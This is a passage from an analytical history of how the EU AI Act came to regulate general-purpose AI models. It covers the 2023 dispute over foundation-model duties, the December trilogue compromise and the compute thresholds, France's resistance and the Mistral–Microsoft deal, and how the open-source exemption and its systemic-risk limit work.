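The Parliament would not accept a law without duties for foundation models. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, told TIME on 14 November that the Council seemed to want "basically nothing" for smaller models and perhaps transparency for bigger ones, which was "an absolute no go". To break the deadlock, Brando Benifei suggested on 15 November that negotiators could remove the rules from the text and leave them to a future EU body and secondary legislation, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. But he did not want that outcome, and it would have meant giving up the Parliament's demand to have the criteria in the Act itself.

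Opposition to the non-paper in the Parliament crossed party lines. Voss, a German Christian Democrat, had resisted a plan in March to classify systems like ChatGPT as high-risk, but he also rejected the non-paper. He pointed out that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information for other companies, which the Parliament was asking for. If the governments agreed that developers should do these things, they needed a reason not to require them by law. Their best reason was that nobody had tested such norms. That is an argument for starting with modest duties that the Commission can revise, and the presidency's plan for the lightest tier was already modest.

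Several groups wrote to the governments directly. On 26 November Atomium, a European organisation for science, media and democracy, published an open letter to Macron, Scholz and Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni. *The new EU AI Act is under threat from lobbyists* (Davies, 2023) reports that the signatories argued that companies left to regulate themselves might put profits before public safety. Two days later, a group of AI experts told the German government that an Act weakened by dropping foundation models "would be regarded as a historic failure". Netzwerk Autorenrechte, an association of 16,500 authors and translators, also protested in its *Offener Brief zur Haltung Deutschlands zur geplanten KI-Grundverordnung*. Creative workers wanted to know what material developers had used for training, which only the developers could tell them.

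The campaign group Control AI commissioned a poll in France, Germany, Italy and Spain. More than two-thirds of respondents supported regulating foundation models, and more than 80% wanted developers, rather than the smaller businesses that distribute or deploy their models, to be legally liable for damage. A campaign's poll on a technical subject is not strong evidence of what voters would demand. But liability was a serious question for small companies, including some that otherwise agreed with the governments.

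The German AI Association (2023), which represents more than 400 mostly small companies, endorsed much of the non-paper on 30 November. It wanted the Act to focus on high-risk applications and rejected tiers based on FLOP. One of its representatives had signed the executives' letter in June. But the association also warned that, without enough documentation, small companies selling high-risk applications built on other companies' models would face costly compliance work, if they could do it at all, and would still carry a liability risk they could not manage. It expected many to give up on the technology.

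The association added that this could hurt European model developers too. The largest developers can afford to promise business customers that they will cover any legal claims over a model's output. If the law left customers with the risk, they would have a reason to buy from a company that could make this promise, probably an American one. The association therefore supported a clear list of minimum duties for model developers towards downstream companies. On this point it was closer to the Parliament than to the governments whose position it welcomed.

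The governments might have replied that the market would solve the problem, because application builders with legal duties would choose well-documented models and so push developers to compete on documentation. That would probably work for a bank or a carmaker, but a start-up with five employees has much less bargaining power with OpenAI or Google.

### Catastrophic risk in the dispute

The presidency's idea of systemic risk already included danger to life at large. On 1 and 2 November, governments had also met at Bletchley Park in Britain to discuss the dangers of frontier models, the most advanced foundation models. *Europe's imperative to shape a safe AI future*, published by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, drew on that discussion to argue against the non-paper. It cited warnings about systems that might one day outsmart humans and called it a paradox that governments would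 regulate everyday applications and smaller businesses while the makers of the most powerful models regulated themselves.

A Verfassungsblog (2023) article published just after the December deal pointed to more immediate dangers, citing the Dutch cyber security centre's concerns that models could help people create malware or carry out biological and chemical terrorism. Its author wanted compulsory red-teaming for all foundation models. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who had signed the statement on extinction, and Gary Marcus, better known for doubting how much language models understand, both expressed concern about weakening the rules.

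O thought that such fears had misled the EU. He told the inquiry in 2026 that after "Elon Musk's letter", the March 2023 call for a pause, the Commission had suddenly decided to regulate large models, and so for the first time to regulate the technology itself instead of its uses. The letter may have added to the pressure, but his sequence of events is wrong. The Commission's proposal had no rules for models, and the Parliament wrote Article 28b to address risks to health, fundamental rights and democracy.

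Some supporters of strict rules were also suspicious of the alarm about AI. Bareis, who wanted binding rules for foundation models, argued that technology companies used an "alarmist and messianic" account of social disruption to pressure regulators and make themselves look indispensable.

Most of the arguments for regulating models do not depend on the risk of catastrophe. Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk* announced a policy brief in which researchers from the AI Now Institute, the Distributed AI Research Institute and other organisations asked the EU to regulate general-purpose AI over its whole life cycle, including its development. Their concerns included the invasion of privacy when developers collect training data. The expert Muller warned in a statement to the Bundestag that flaws in one model could spread to countless applications. The authors' complaint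 about copyright and the small companies' complaint about liability do not depend on catastrophic risk either.

Some of the governments' supporters also had practical objections. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2023) and its co-signatories wrote on 23 November that nobody could measure whether a model was "high-impact". Even people who take catastrophic risk very seriously have to answer that objection.

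Bias, copyright and missing documentation can be problems with any foundation model, so they justify duties for all developers, as the Parliament had proposed in June. The case for an upper tier, in which only a few models face outside testing, depends much more on the belief that the most capable models can cause catastrophic harm that others cannot.

### Does the risk lie only in applications?

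A model does no harm until someone uses it. O gave the inquiry a list of uses for a powerful model, from studying clouds at the French weather service to recommending cat videos, and he saw no sense in applying the same rules to all of them. He also borrowed a comparison with hammers, which no law regulates, although the law forbids hitting people with them. Chatelain answered that a hammer does not decide where it strikes. She was referring to the algorithms that choose what people see on online platforms, but her reply also applies to language models, since their users do not choose every word of the output.

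The comparison with C has the same weakness. A compiler translates the programmer's code without adding any knowledge, whereas a language model can supply the plan and write the code. Its training also partly determines how it responds to a dangerous request. Mensch's comparison with an engine does little to support his case, because the EU regulates engines. Under a 2016 regulation, manufacturers need emissions approval before they can sell engines for off-road machinery, from chainsaws to excavators.

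Some harm also occurs before any application exists, such as when a developer unlawfully collects personal data or copies protected books for training. This contradicts the claim that risk arises only in applications. It does not prove that the AI Act had to cover such harm, because data protection and copyright law already cover much of it, as the German AI Association pointed out.

The claim is weakest for deliberate misuse. The Act's rules for high-risk uses bind companies that sell or deploy AI systems in certain areas. Someone who downloads a model to write malware is not such a company and will not follow the rules. Mensch's answer was to ban malware and strengthen networks. This is sensible, but it fails if attackers are hard to catch and a new model finds weaknesses faster than defenders can repair them.

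This problem became practical in 2026, when Anthropic gave companies such as Amazon, Apple and Nvidia early access to its model Mythos so they could strengthen their defences first. The danger came from the model's capabilities, and Anthropic had to deal with it before release. Nobody can withdraw a model's weights once they are openly released, and CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, estimated that an open-source equivalent would follow about six months after such a capability first appeared.

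The German digital association Bitkom made a better argument for the governments' side. It said that a model's size does not measure its risk, and that a developer cannot foresee and fully prevent the effects of every application. Both points are true, and they are good reasons to set any threshold carefully and not to hold developers responsible for everything that others do with a model. But a developer can still test for known dangers, record what it finds and tell its customers.

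The three governments accepted in practice that some of the risk lay in the models, not only in their applications. They wanted their codes of conduct to ensure "the security of the foundation models against abuse", and they suggested that model cards cover bias and red-teaming. Their disagreement with the Parliament was over whether the law should require developers to do this work and penalise those who did not.

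## The compromise of December 2023 and its adoption

On 19 November 2023, the day after France, Germany and Italy circulated their non-paper, the Commission proposed a compromise that kept the two tiers the three governments had rejected and added the model cards and codes they had asked for. Every provider would describe its model in a model card. Providers of models with systemic risk would have further duties, and the Commission planned to identify these models at first by computing power. The Commission would also draw up non-binding codes of practice with guidance on how to comply. The text did not mention sanctions, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023).

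The Commission also replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model", which the final Act uses. The definition that DLA Piper quotes covered any model able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks "regardless of the way the model is released on the market", so it would include models that developers gave away as well as those they sold access to.

Negotiators discussed the text on 21 November, and it became the new basis for the talks. Three days later, the Parliament's team answered that it could accept codes of practice only as a complement to binding transparency rules for all models. It also wanted small companies, civil society and academics to draft the codes.

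Agence Europe's *'AI Act', European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reported that another meeting on 27 November brought no progress. For models with systemic risk, the Parliament wanted binding rules on cybersecurity, evaluation, testing and environmental impact. The Spanish presidency had no mandate from the governments to go beyond codes of conduct, and replied that it would not do so.

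### The presidency's draft of 28 November

The next day, the presidency asked the ambassadors for a mandate that went further. Its draft, Council of the European Union document 16097/23, included binding duties, central supervision by the Commission and fines, although the presidency described the duties as "very limited".

A model could enter the upper tier in three ways:

- If its training took more than 10^26 FLOP, the law would presume that it had "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.
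- If its provider had made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union, the law would presume that its reach gave it a significant impact on the EU market.
- The AI Office could decide that a model had equivalent capabilities or impact, taking into account its size, training data, training cost and benchmark results.

A provider whose model met the first or second condition would have to notify the Commission within two weeks, but could argue that its model was an exception and posed no systemic risk.

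The presidency did not explain its choice of compute figure, which was the same as in President Biden's executive order of the month before. No publicly known model had used that much compute, so the first models in the tier would probably have qualified by their number of users. This could have been awkward for Mistral, because a start-up that sold small models successfully might have reached 10,000 business customers, and the law would then have presumed that its models posed systemic risk. An open-weight model, whose users need not register, could have spread widely without reaching the limit. In October the presidency had planned a separate tier, with fewer duties, for systems with many users.

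All providers would have to evaluate their models using standardised methods, document them, inform downstream companies, respect copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. They would also have to make AI-generated output detectable. Providers in the upper tier would also have to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect their models against cyberattacks and help the Commission prepare codes of practice.

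The presidency had dropped two of its strictest demands from October, which were red-teaming by approved outsiders and regular independent checks after release. Instead, the AI Office could evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if it lacked the information to judge compliance or wanted to investigate a systemic risk. If an evaluation raised serious concern, the Office could have the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

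Codes of practice were to be the normal route to compliance. The Commission would invite all providers to take part, while civil society and others "may support the process", a smaller role than the Parliament had wanted. A provider that followed a code approved by the Commission would be presumed to meet the duties the code covered. A provider that did not follow one would have to show the Commission another adequate means of compliance, which could be a different self-regulatory scheme.

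The presidency left the maximum fine blank, as "[X]%" of worldwide turnover. It proposed that fines start only after a delay, provisionally one year from the publication of the necessary implementing acts, to give providers time to adapt. The three governments had asked for an initial period without sanctions, and the presidency offered them one with a fixed end.

The draft contained no exemption for open-source models. In its covering note, the presidency only asked the ambassadors whether they could accept an exemption for open-source models without systemic risk and open-source systems that were not high-risk. It also asked whether the codes for the upper tier could cover how to measure energy consumption.

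The ambassadors discussed the draft on 1 December. Table.Media reported that France still opposed tough rules and called for "regulated self-regulation", while other governments were somewhat more flexible. The presidency was confident that it could get France, Germany and Italy to support a common Council position again.

### The trilogue of 6 to 8 December

The trilogue started at 3 p.m. on Wednesday 6 December. The negotiators worked through the night and provisionally settled the rules for models before stopping at 1 p.m. on Thursday. During the session, the Council briefly announced an agreement on the Act on its website by mistake, according to IAPP (2023). The negotiators were still far apart on law enforcement, especially police use of biometric identification in public. They returned to this on Friday and reached a deal on the whole Act shortly before midnight, after more than 37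 hours of talks.

Two news reports on leaked documents describe what the negotiators agreed about AI models. AIPressRoom's *EU 'final' talks to fix AI rules to run into second day* reproduces the TechCrunch report, and Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) quotes the Euractiv report. The table compares the agreement with the presidency's draft.

| Subject | Draft of 28 November | Agreement of December |
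|---|---|---|
| Compute that triggers the presumption | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than 10^25 FLOP |
| Business users | 10,000 registered users trigger a second presumption | One of several criteria for a decision by the AI Office |
| Open-source models | No exemption; a question to the governments | Exempt from most duties, unless they pose systemic risk |
| Evaluation by standardised methods | All models | Models with systemic risk |
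| Adversarial testing (red-teaming) | Providers describe any that they do | Compulsory for models with systemic risk |
| Energy consumption | A possible topic for the codes | Providers must report it |
| Codes of practice | A way to show compliance | A way to show compliance until a harmonised standard exists |

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Manufacturers have long used such standards to show that their products meet EU safety law.

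The lower compute threshold brought more models into the upper tier. With chips that each sustain 3 × 10^14 operations per second, a developer could reach the new threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 100 days using about 3,900 chips, while the earlier threshold would have required almost 39,000. In *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, Hacker (2023) thought that GPT-4, possibly Google's Gemini and perhaps one or two other models exceeded the new threshold. The change to the user count narrowed the tier, because a small model could no longer enter it automatically by being popular.

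The two changes made the tier depend mainly on how much computation went into a model. On 1 December, Stanford CRFM, a research centre on foundation models, had argued that governments should instead base their scrutiny on a model's demonstrated impact on society. It suggested measures such as the number of paying customers or of high-risk applications built on the model. Users of open models are hard to count, so it suggested that companies could declare which models their applications depend on, much as scientific papers cite earlier papers, and regulators could add up the declarations.

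Compute measures a model's influence less accurately than demonstrated impact would, but it is available during training. A regulator that waits for demonstrated impact acts only after many people have started using a model, which is too late if its weights are open. Compute is therefore more useful if the aim is to find dangerous capabilities before release.

### Who asked for the changes

Agence Europe, Euractiv and TechCrunch did not say in their reports on the deal who had asked for the lower threshold. The Parliament is the most likely source, but this is only an inference from its wish for stricter rules and France's continued push for a review of the threshold two months later.

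They also did not name anyone behind the change to the user count. In its October paper, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*, Google had asked the negotiators to reject a tier based on numbers of users. The paper addressed the earlier outline, so it does not show that Google influenced the December text. The change would have benefited any company, including Mistral, that expected many business customers for a modest model.

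The origin of the open-source exemption is also uncertain. In June, the Parliament had written an exemption for open-source components that did not cover foundation models. France had pushed for concessions for open-source companies such as Mistral, according to Euronews. The presidency put the question to the ambassadors without saying who had raised it. Both sides had reasons to accept the exemption, which may be why it went through quickly.

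The evidence that the Parliament influenced other changes is stronger. On 27 November it had asked for binding rules on evaluation, testing and environmental impact for models with systemic risk, and the December text included compulsory adversarial testing and energy reporting. The Parliament also prevailed on who controls later changes to the threshold. For these changes, the final Act uses delegated acts, which either the Parliament or the Council can block. The presidency had intended to insist on implementing acts, which leave the member states in control, but had warned the ambassadors that it might have to concede some delegated acts.

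### What each side won

Agence Europe judged that the Parliament's approach had prevailed on models and the Council's on security. For example, the Parliament gave up its demand for a complete ban on real-time biometric identification by the police. This looks like a trade, and Dragoș Tudorache had said in November that negotiators had to solve these issues together. But Agence Europe did not report an explicit exchange.

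The three governments lost on the main question in the dispute. The Act would put legal duties on model developers, however their models were later used, and the Commission could fine developers that failed to comply. The Parliament also got a figure for the threshold into the Act itself, instead of leaving it to later legislation.

The Parliament had wanted every provider of a foundation model to identify and reduce risks, but under the compromise most would only have to provide information and respect copyright. Hacker, a law professor, called these minimum standards "extremely toothless". He wanted cybersecurity and red-teaming rules to apply to all models, and the upper tier to start at 10^24 FLOP, which he thought would include GPT-3.5, Claude and Bard. He also regretted that upper-tier providers could do their red-teaming without outsiders.

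Hacker went much further on open models. He argued that users can easily remove the safety features of a downloaded model, and recommended a ban on open-sourcing models trained with around 10^23 FLOP. A model with 9 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens would exceed that, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. The proposal would have ended most open development of language models in Europe, and none of the three institutions had suggested anything similar.

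He also cited an estimate by The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, that compliance would cost about 1% of the cost of developing a model trained with 10^24 FLOP. Stanford CRFM had rated most of the disclosures it recommended as "minimal cost", since developers already had the information. But its ratings left out the cost of lawyers, which Cédric O complained about in 2026 on behalf of small newcomers. Neither estimate shows that compliance would be cheap for a start-up with a much smaller budget.

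The December deal kept a form of the self-regulation that the governments had demanded, through codes of practice, but backed it with binding law. The law sets general duties, such as assessing and reducing systemic risks, and the codes describe how providers can fulfil them. A provider may refuse to follow a code, but it must still fulfil the duties.

Whoever writes the code can make "assess and reduce" a serious obligation or a formality, depending on how demanding the code is. Hacker welcomed the arrangement because it would draw on the industry's knowledge and give companies legal certainty. He called it "regulated self-regulation", the term France had used nine days earlier for what it wanted instead of tough rules.

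The presidency's October outline had already included a code for providers of very capable models, so the idea did not come only from the three governments. The non-paper helped turn this minor part of the plan into the main way to comply for all general-purpose models.

### French resistance until February 2024

President Macron criticised the deal in a speech in Toulouse on 11 December, three days after negotiators reached it. He said that Europe risked regulating "things that we no longer produce or invent", according to Brussels Signal's *EU's AI regulation framework 'not a good idea', Macron says* (2023). He complained that British companies would not face the same restrictions, and said that the EU would have to reconsider the rules if it lost leaders or pioneers because of them. Futu, an investors' news service, reported that he was particularly worried about the rules for foundation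 models.

Mistral 7B, the model on which Mistral had built its reputation, was far below the threshold for the strictest of those rules. With about 7 billion parameters, it would have needed some 240 trillion tokens of training data to reach 10^25 FLOP, far more than developers were using. Macron's concern makes more sense for the larger models that Mistral hoped to build.

The governments still had to approve the deal. Bertuzzi (2024) reported that some of them tried informally to influence the recitals during the technical work that followed, but the negotiators had already fixed the articles. Belgium took over the Council presidency in January and presented the final text on the 24th. It treated the text as a take-it-or-leave-it offer because the Parliament might not have agreed to major changes.

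France tried to delay the vote and to gather enough opposition to win concessions or even reject the deal. The office of its economy minister, Bruno Le Maire, called for new talks with the Parliament, and the Belgians answered that there was no time, according to PYMNTS's *EU Member Countries Unanimously Approve Groundbreaking Artificial Intelligence Act Amid Controversy*. Germany, Italy and Austria also had reservations. The four states together could have blocked the Act, but France, Italy and Austria, with about 30% of the Union's population, could not do so without Germany.

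Germany gave way on 30 January, after its digital minister, Volker Wissing, had become isolated in the governing coalition. According to IAPP's *EU countries vote unanimously to approve AI Act*, his spokesman called the change a compromise and said that Germany had asked the Commission to clarify that the Act did not apply to AI in medical devices. That request did not concern general-purpose models. Italy also decided not to oppose the Act. It had no leading AI start-up to protect and had just taken over the presidency of the G7, where AI was an important topic.

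The French government was divided. The economy ministry criticized the Act, but the culture ministry wanted the protection it gave authors and other rights holders, and the interior ministry was satisfied with the exceptions for the police. On 2 February 2024, the ambassadors of all 27 member states approved the text.

France attached what it called "strict conditions" to its support. It wanted the EU to protect trade secrets, reassess the threshold for systemic risk and apply the Act without holding back competitive models. Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement* reported that France had obtained regular updates of the threshold and a mention of business secrecy in a recital. The economy ministry said the French position had become favourable "because we have been heard."

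These gains were small, because the presidency's November draft had already let the Commission update the threshold and protected trade secrets in the articles on documentation. One of Agence Europe's sources also confirmed that the definition of models with systemic risk had not changed.

### Mistral's deal with Microsoft

On 26 February, Microsoft announced that it was investing €15 million in Mistral and would offer the company's models on its cloud service, Azure. The investment would convert into shares in Mistral's next funding round. On the same day, Mistral presented a new model, Mistral Large. It did not publish the model's weights, so the open-source exemption would not have covered it.

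The announcement caused anger in the Parliament, where many members remembered the argument that lighter rules would help European companies compete with American ones. In RTÉ's *Microsoft's deal with Mistral AI faces EU scrutiny*, Kim van Sparrentak said this argument "seems to have been a front for American-influenced big tech lobby". Alexandra Geese, another Green member, wanted an investigation. The Commission, which was already looking at Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, said it would analyse the agreement.

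Kai Zenner, an adviser to Axel Voss, told Euronews that Mistral had warned it would have to work with companies like Microsoft if its wishes were not met. "Now they got all their wishes, and they do it anyway," he said. Arthur Mensch had opposed any regulation of the models themselves, however, so Mistral had not got everything it wanted. Brando Benifei concluded, more accurately, that the Parliament had been right not to weaken the rules for models with systemic risk.

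The French economy ministry said it had learned of the deal only on the day it was announced, and denied having favoured Mistral in the negotiations. Zenner also thought the deal had surprised the government. Marina Ferrari, France's junior minister for digital affairs, defended the partnership in parliament as good news for France and Europe. In the exchange, published in the Assemblée nationale's *Intelligence artificielle* (2024), a member of her own camp asked about Mistral's "renunciation" of open source, and Ferrari answered that the company had combined open-source and commercial products from the beginning.

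Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, attributed the partnership to Mistral's need for computing power. Developers of advanced models need enormous amounts of it, and a few large companies control most of the supply. If that is right, Mistral would probably have needed such a partner under any version of the Act. The deal undermines the governments' suggestion that lighter rules would keep European developers independent, though it does not prove that their worries about compliance costs were insincere.

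The relationship has since grown. Dastin reports in *Microsoft to fund Mistral's European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal* that Microsoft agreed in July 2026 to spend billions of dollars on Mistral's computing infrastructure in Europe, without taking a new stake. The agreement also lets Microsoft's customers use Mistral's data centres in France, so each company now relies on the other for some of its capacity.

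### Adoption

The controversy over Microsoft did not delay the Act. The Parliament approved it on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The Council gave its final approval on 21 May, and the Act entered into force on 1 August. Its duties for providers of new general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine those providers until 2 August 2026.

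## What the exemption for open-source models covers

Several articles of the AI Act contain exemptions for open-source AI. Article 2(12) concerns AI systems, Article 53(2) concerns the documentation of general-purpose models, and Article 54(6) concerns the representative that providers from outside the EU must appoint. The last two matter most to model developers.

### Open-source AI systems

An AI system combines a model with whatever people need to use it, such as a chat window. Under Article 2(12), the Act does not apply to systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk, involve a prohibited practice or fall under Article 50's disclosure rules for chatbots and AI-generated content.

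These exceptions leave little for the exemption to cover. Osborne (2025), in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, pointed out that it can only help systems with minimal or no risk, such as spam filters, which have no duties under the Act anyway. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* identified only one effect, relief from the Article 4 duty to make sure that staff understand AI.

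### The duties of model providers

Article 53 gives providers of general-purpose models four main duties, and its second paragraph lifts two of them for open-source models. Article 54 places a further duty on providers outside the EU, which is also lifted for open-source models. The wording of the Article 53 exemption was unchanged in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

| Duty | Open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
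|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities, Article 53(1)(a) | Waived | Applies |
| Inform companies that build on the model, Article 53(1)(b) | Waived | Applies |
| Have a copyright policy, Article 53(1)(c) | Applies | Applies |
| Publish a summary of the training content, Article 53(1)(d) | Applies | Applies |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere, Article 54 | Waived | Applies |
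| Test the model and reduce systemic risks, Article 55 | Never applied | Applies |

The technical documentation describes the model's architecture, training, testing, computing resources and energy consumption, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The AI Office can ask for this documentation at any time. The information for other companies covers the tasks the model is suited to, the technical requirements for building it into a product and the origin of its training data.

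The representative must check that the provider has written the documentation, keep a copy for ten years and answer the AI Office's requests. If it has reason to think that the provider is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the Office why. Without a representative, the Office may have nobody inside the Union to contact when an American or Chinese developer fails to publish its training summary.

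The two remaining duties are to have a copyright policy and to publish a summary of the training data. They still apply because, according to Recital 104, an open-source release does not necessarily reveal what data the developer used or how it complied with copyright law. The policy must respect rights holders' refusals to have their work used, and the summary must follow a template from the AI Office.

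The Act does not require providers of ordinary models, open or closed, to make them safe, so the exemption does not remove any such duty.

### Which licences qualify

Recital 102 gives two reasons for the exemption. Open-source models can contribute to research, innovation and economic growth, and they are already transparent if the developer publishes the weights and information on the model's architecture and usage. The licence must let people freely "access, use, modify and redistribute" the model.

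The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out how it reads these conditions. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines. If a licence withholds any of the four rights, the provider loses the whole exemption. The Commission's examples of disqualifying terms are:

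- permission for non-commercial or research use only;
- a ban on distributing the model or its components;
- a requirement to obtain another licence once the number of users passes a limit;
- separate commercial licences for specific uses.

A licence may require people to credit the developer and to use the same or comparable terms if they pass on the model. The developer may also verify users before they download the model, as long as it does not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin.

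The guidelines also allow a licence to restrict uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restriction is proportionate and objective. *The EU AI Act* (2024, updated July 2025), by the law firm Orrick, notes that this permission was missing from the Commission's draft. The permission departs from the traditional definition of open-source software, which forbids any restriction by field of use.

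The change matters for models such as BLOOM, a multilingual language model built by more than 1,200 researchers in the BigScience project. Its "responsible AI" licence forbids a list of harmful uses, so BLOOM would not qualify for the exemption under a strict reading of "free use", even though it was one of the most open large projects of its time. Whether it qualifies under the final guidelines depends on whether each restriction is proportionate. This test is fairer, but its result is harder for a developer to predict.

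To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish information about the model as well as release it under a suitable licence. At a minimum, the developer must describe the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limits, and what other companies need to integrate it. This replaces part of the documentation that the exemption waives. An open-source developer must therefore publish some information that a closed provider may give only to its customers, but it need not publish the model's energy consumption or a full account of its testing.

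A provider that needs the exemption must publish a description of its model, and many developers may not know this. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026), an analysis of the model repository Hugging Face, suggests that some publishers wrongly rely on the exemption merely because they have uploaded a model there. It cites earlier research that found a model card, where such a description usually appears, for fewer than half of the models. That figure does not measure how many providers break the law, because many models in the repository are too small or specialised to count as general-purpose.

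### What counts as charging

The condition against monetisation comes from Recital 103, under which components offered "against a price or otherwise monetised" do not qualify for the exemption. Article 53(2) itself does not mention money. The Commission treats the condition as part of the test for the exemption, but recitals cannot override articles, so a provider that lost the exemption for this reason would have grounds to challenge the decision in court.

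Under the guidelines, a provider counts as charging for a model if academics can use it free but companies must pay, or if users must buy support or maintenance to get access. The provider is also charging if the model is available only on its own website and users there must pay or see advertisements. It may still sell optional services, including premium versions with extra features. A company such as Mistral can therefore publish a model under an open-source licence and also sell access to a copy on its own servers.

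The recital is stricter about support, listing paid technical support as a form of monetisation whether or not customers have a choice. Read literally, it would exclude many companies that give away software and charge customers for help running it. The Commission's reading makes more sense for a law meant to encourage open-source business, though it departs from the recital's literal wording.

The Commission's guidelines are stricter than the recital on personal data. Under the recital, a developer can process users' data and keep the exemption if the sole purpose is to improve security, compatibility or interoperability. Under the guidelines, the purpose must be security alone, and the developer must make no commercial gain. Neither text counts transactions between microenterprises, the EU's smallest class of company, as monetisation.

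### Two cases

Suppose an American company trains a language model with 7 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens and uploads it to Hugging Face under Apache 2.0, a common open-source licence. Training took about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. The Commission generally treats a model that generates language as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP, so the Act probably applies. The threshold for systemic risk is about 60 times higher than this model's total.

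Apache 2.0 lets anyone use, modify and redistribute a model, mainly on condition that they keep the legal notices. A company that releases a model under this licence qualifies for the exemption if it also publishes the architecture and the required information on usage, and charges nothing for the model. It does not have to write the technical documentation, prepare information for companies that build on the model or appoint a representative in the EU. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the model's training content. A guide on Hugging Face, *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), gives the language model OLMo 2 as an example of a model that qualifies. The Act does not apply to a model that a university develops solely for scientific research.

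The same guide lists Meta's Llama 3-8B as a model that does not qualify. Anyone can download the weights, and most companies can use them commercially for free. But the licence requires any company that had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model to ask Meta for separate permission. The guidelines rule out this kind of limit. Some of Meta's other restrictions, such as bans on dangerous uses, might be acceptable as safety terms, but the user limit still disqualifies the model.

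Meta therefore has all four duties under Article 53, although it has until 2 August 2027 to meet them because it released Llama 3 before the rules applied. Withdrawing the whole exemption, even over a clause that affects only a handful of rivals, avoids the need to judge how much restriction is too much. If that judgement were needed, developers would have a reason to test the limit with every new licence. The rule may still seem harsh, and it would be harder on a start-up that copied Meta's licence than on Meta, which can easily afford the paperwork.

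Companies that adapt either model rarely take on duties of their own. The Commission generally treats them as providers only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training compute, or about 5.6 × 10^22 FLOP for the 7-billion-parameter model. Even then, they only have to document their own changes and data.

### Does the exemption reward partial openness?

Critics worried that developers would obtain the exemption without being very open. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) warned in June 2025 of "open-washing", in which a company calls its model open source while withholding documentation or parts of the technology, or limiting access through sign-up forms and restrictive licences. The Act does not define a free and open-source licence in detail, and the guidelines had not been published at that point.

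*Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) described a dilemma in defining "open source". If the term required developers to release their training data, most open-weight models would lose the exemption. If it required only open weights, highly capable models might escape scrutiny. The danger is smaller than this suggests, because a highly capable model can enter the systemic-risk tier under any licence, and failing the open-source test does not by itself put a less capable model there. The definition determines who must write documentation and appoint a representative.

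The guidelines settled much of the problem with licences. They did not require developers to release training data, and the Commission could hardly have added that condition to an article that lists only the weights, architecture and usage information. In *Open Source and AI*, the French consultancy inno3 calls this definition minimalist because it guarantees neither access to the data nor the practical ability to reproduce the model. The criticism is fair if the exemption is meant to support open science, because the mandatory summary tells outsiders roughly what data a developer used but does not let them retrain the model.

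Bertelsmann Stiftung objected that companies using open-source models in high-risk products often had no legal means of getting the information they needed from the developer, according to industry representatives it interviewed. The German AI Association had foreseen this problem in 2023. The public information that the guidelines require will help, but may not cover everything that a maker of medical or recruitment software has to prove.

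The study also criticised the lack of data on energy. It proposed that large companies disclose the computing resources and energy they used even if their models are open source, and that only small and medium-sized companies keep that part of the exemption. This would be a modest improvement. Large developers already track their computing costs, and the official argument that open models are already transparent does not apply to energy, because publishing a model's weights does not reveal how much electricity was used to train it.

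### Why the exemption ends at systemic risk

Under recital 104, a provider cannot avoid the duties for a model with systemic risk merely because the model is transparent and has an open-source licence. The exemption exists because published weights and a good description can replace some paperwork, but they do not show whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, or prevent it from doing so.

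A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will reach the compute threshold. It usually knows this before training ends because it has to reserve the computing power in advance. According to Recital 112, early notice is especially important for a planned open-source release, since the necessary measures "may be more difficult to implement" afterwards.

The developer of an open model can publish a safer version, but nobody has to install it. The Commission can order a provider to recall a model, and the provider can delete its own files, but other people's copies will keep working. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that the Code of Practice therefore encourages open-weight developers to concentrate on safeguards before release.

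Some safeguards conflict with an open-source licence even before release. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), which examines a biological model, describes restricting access to a model as a typical way to reduce the risk of bioweapons. The guidelines allow open-source developers to verify users, but anyone who passes must be free to redistribute the model, so the check controls only the first download.

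The Act does not prohibit providers from releasing models with systemic risk as open source. But if a provider finds that only restricted access would reduce a risk enough, it cannot release the model openly and still meet its duties.

### Should the limit stay?

The main dispute about widening the exemption is whether developers of open models with systemic risk should be freed from the duties to test for and reduce those risks, as well as from the documentation duties. Lifting only the documentation duties would save developers little work, because they would still have to record their tests, and the AI Office would find those tests harder to check.

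Supporters of open models, including the European AI Forum in 2023, argue that publishing a model lets outsiders examine it. *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, a 2023 paper by EleutherAI, GitHub, Hugging Face and others, gives the example of Lensa, an app that turned women's photographs into sexualised pictures. A reporter was able to trace the behaviour to particular images in the training data because the dataset was public. EleutherAI also released Pythia, 16 language models with 154 saved stages of training each, so that researchers could study how models memorise text.

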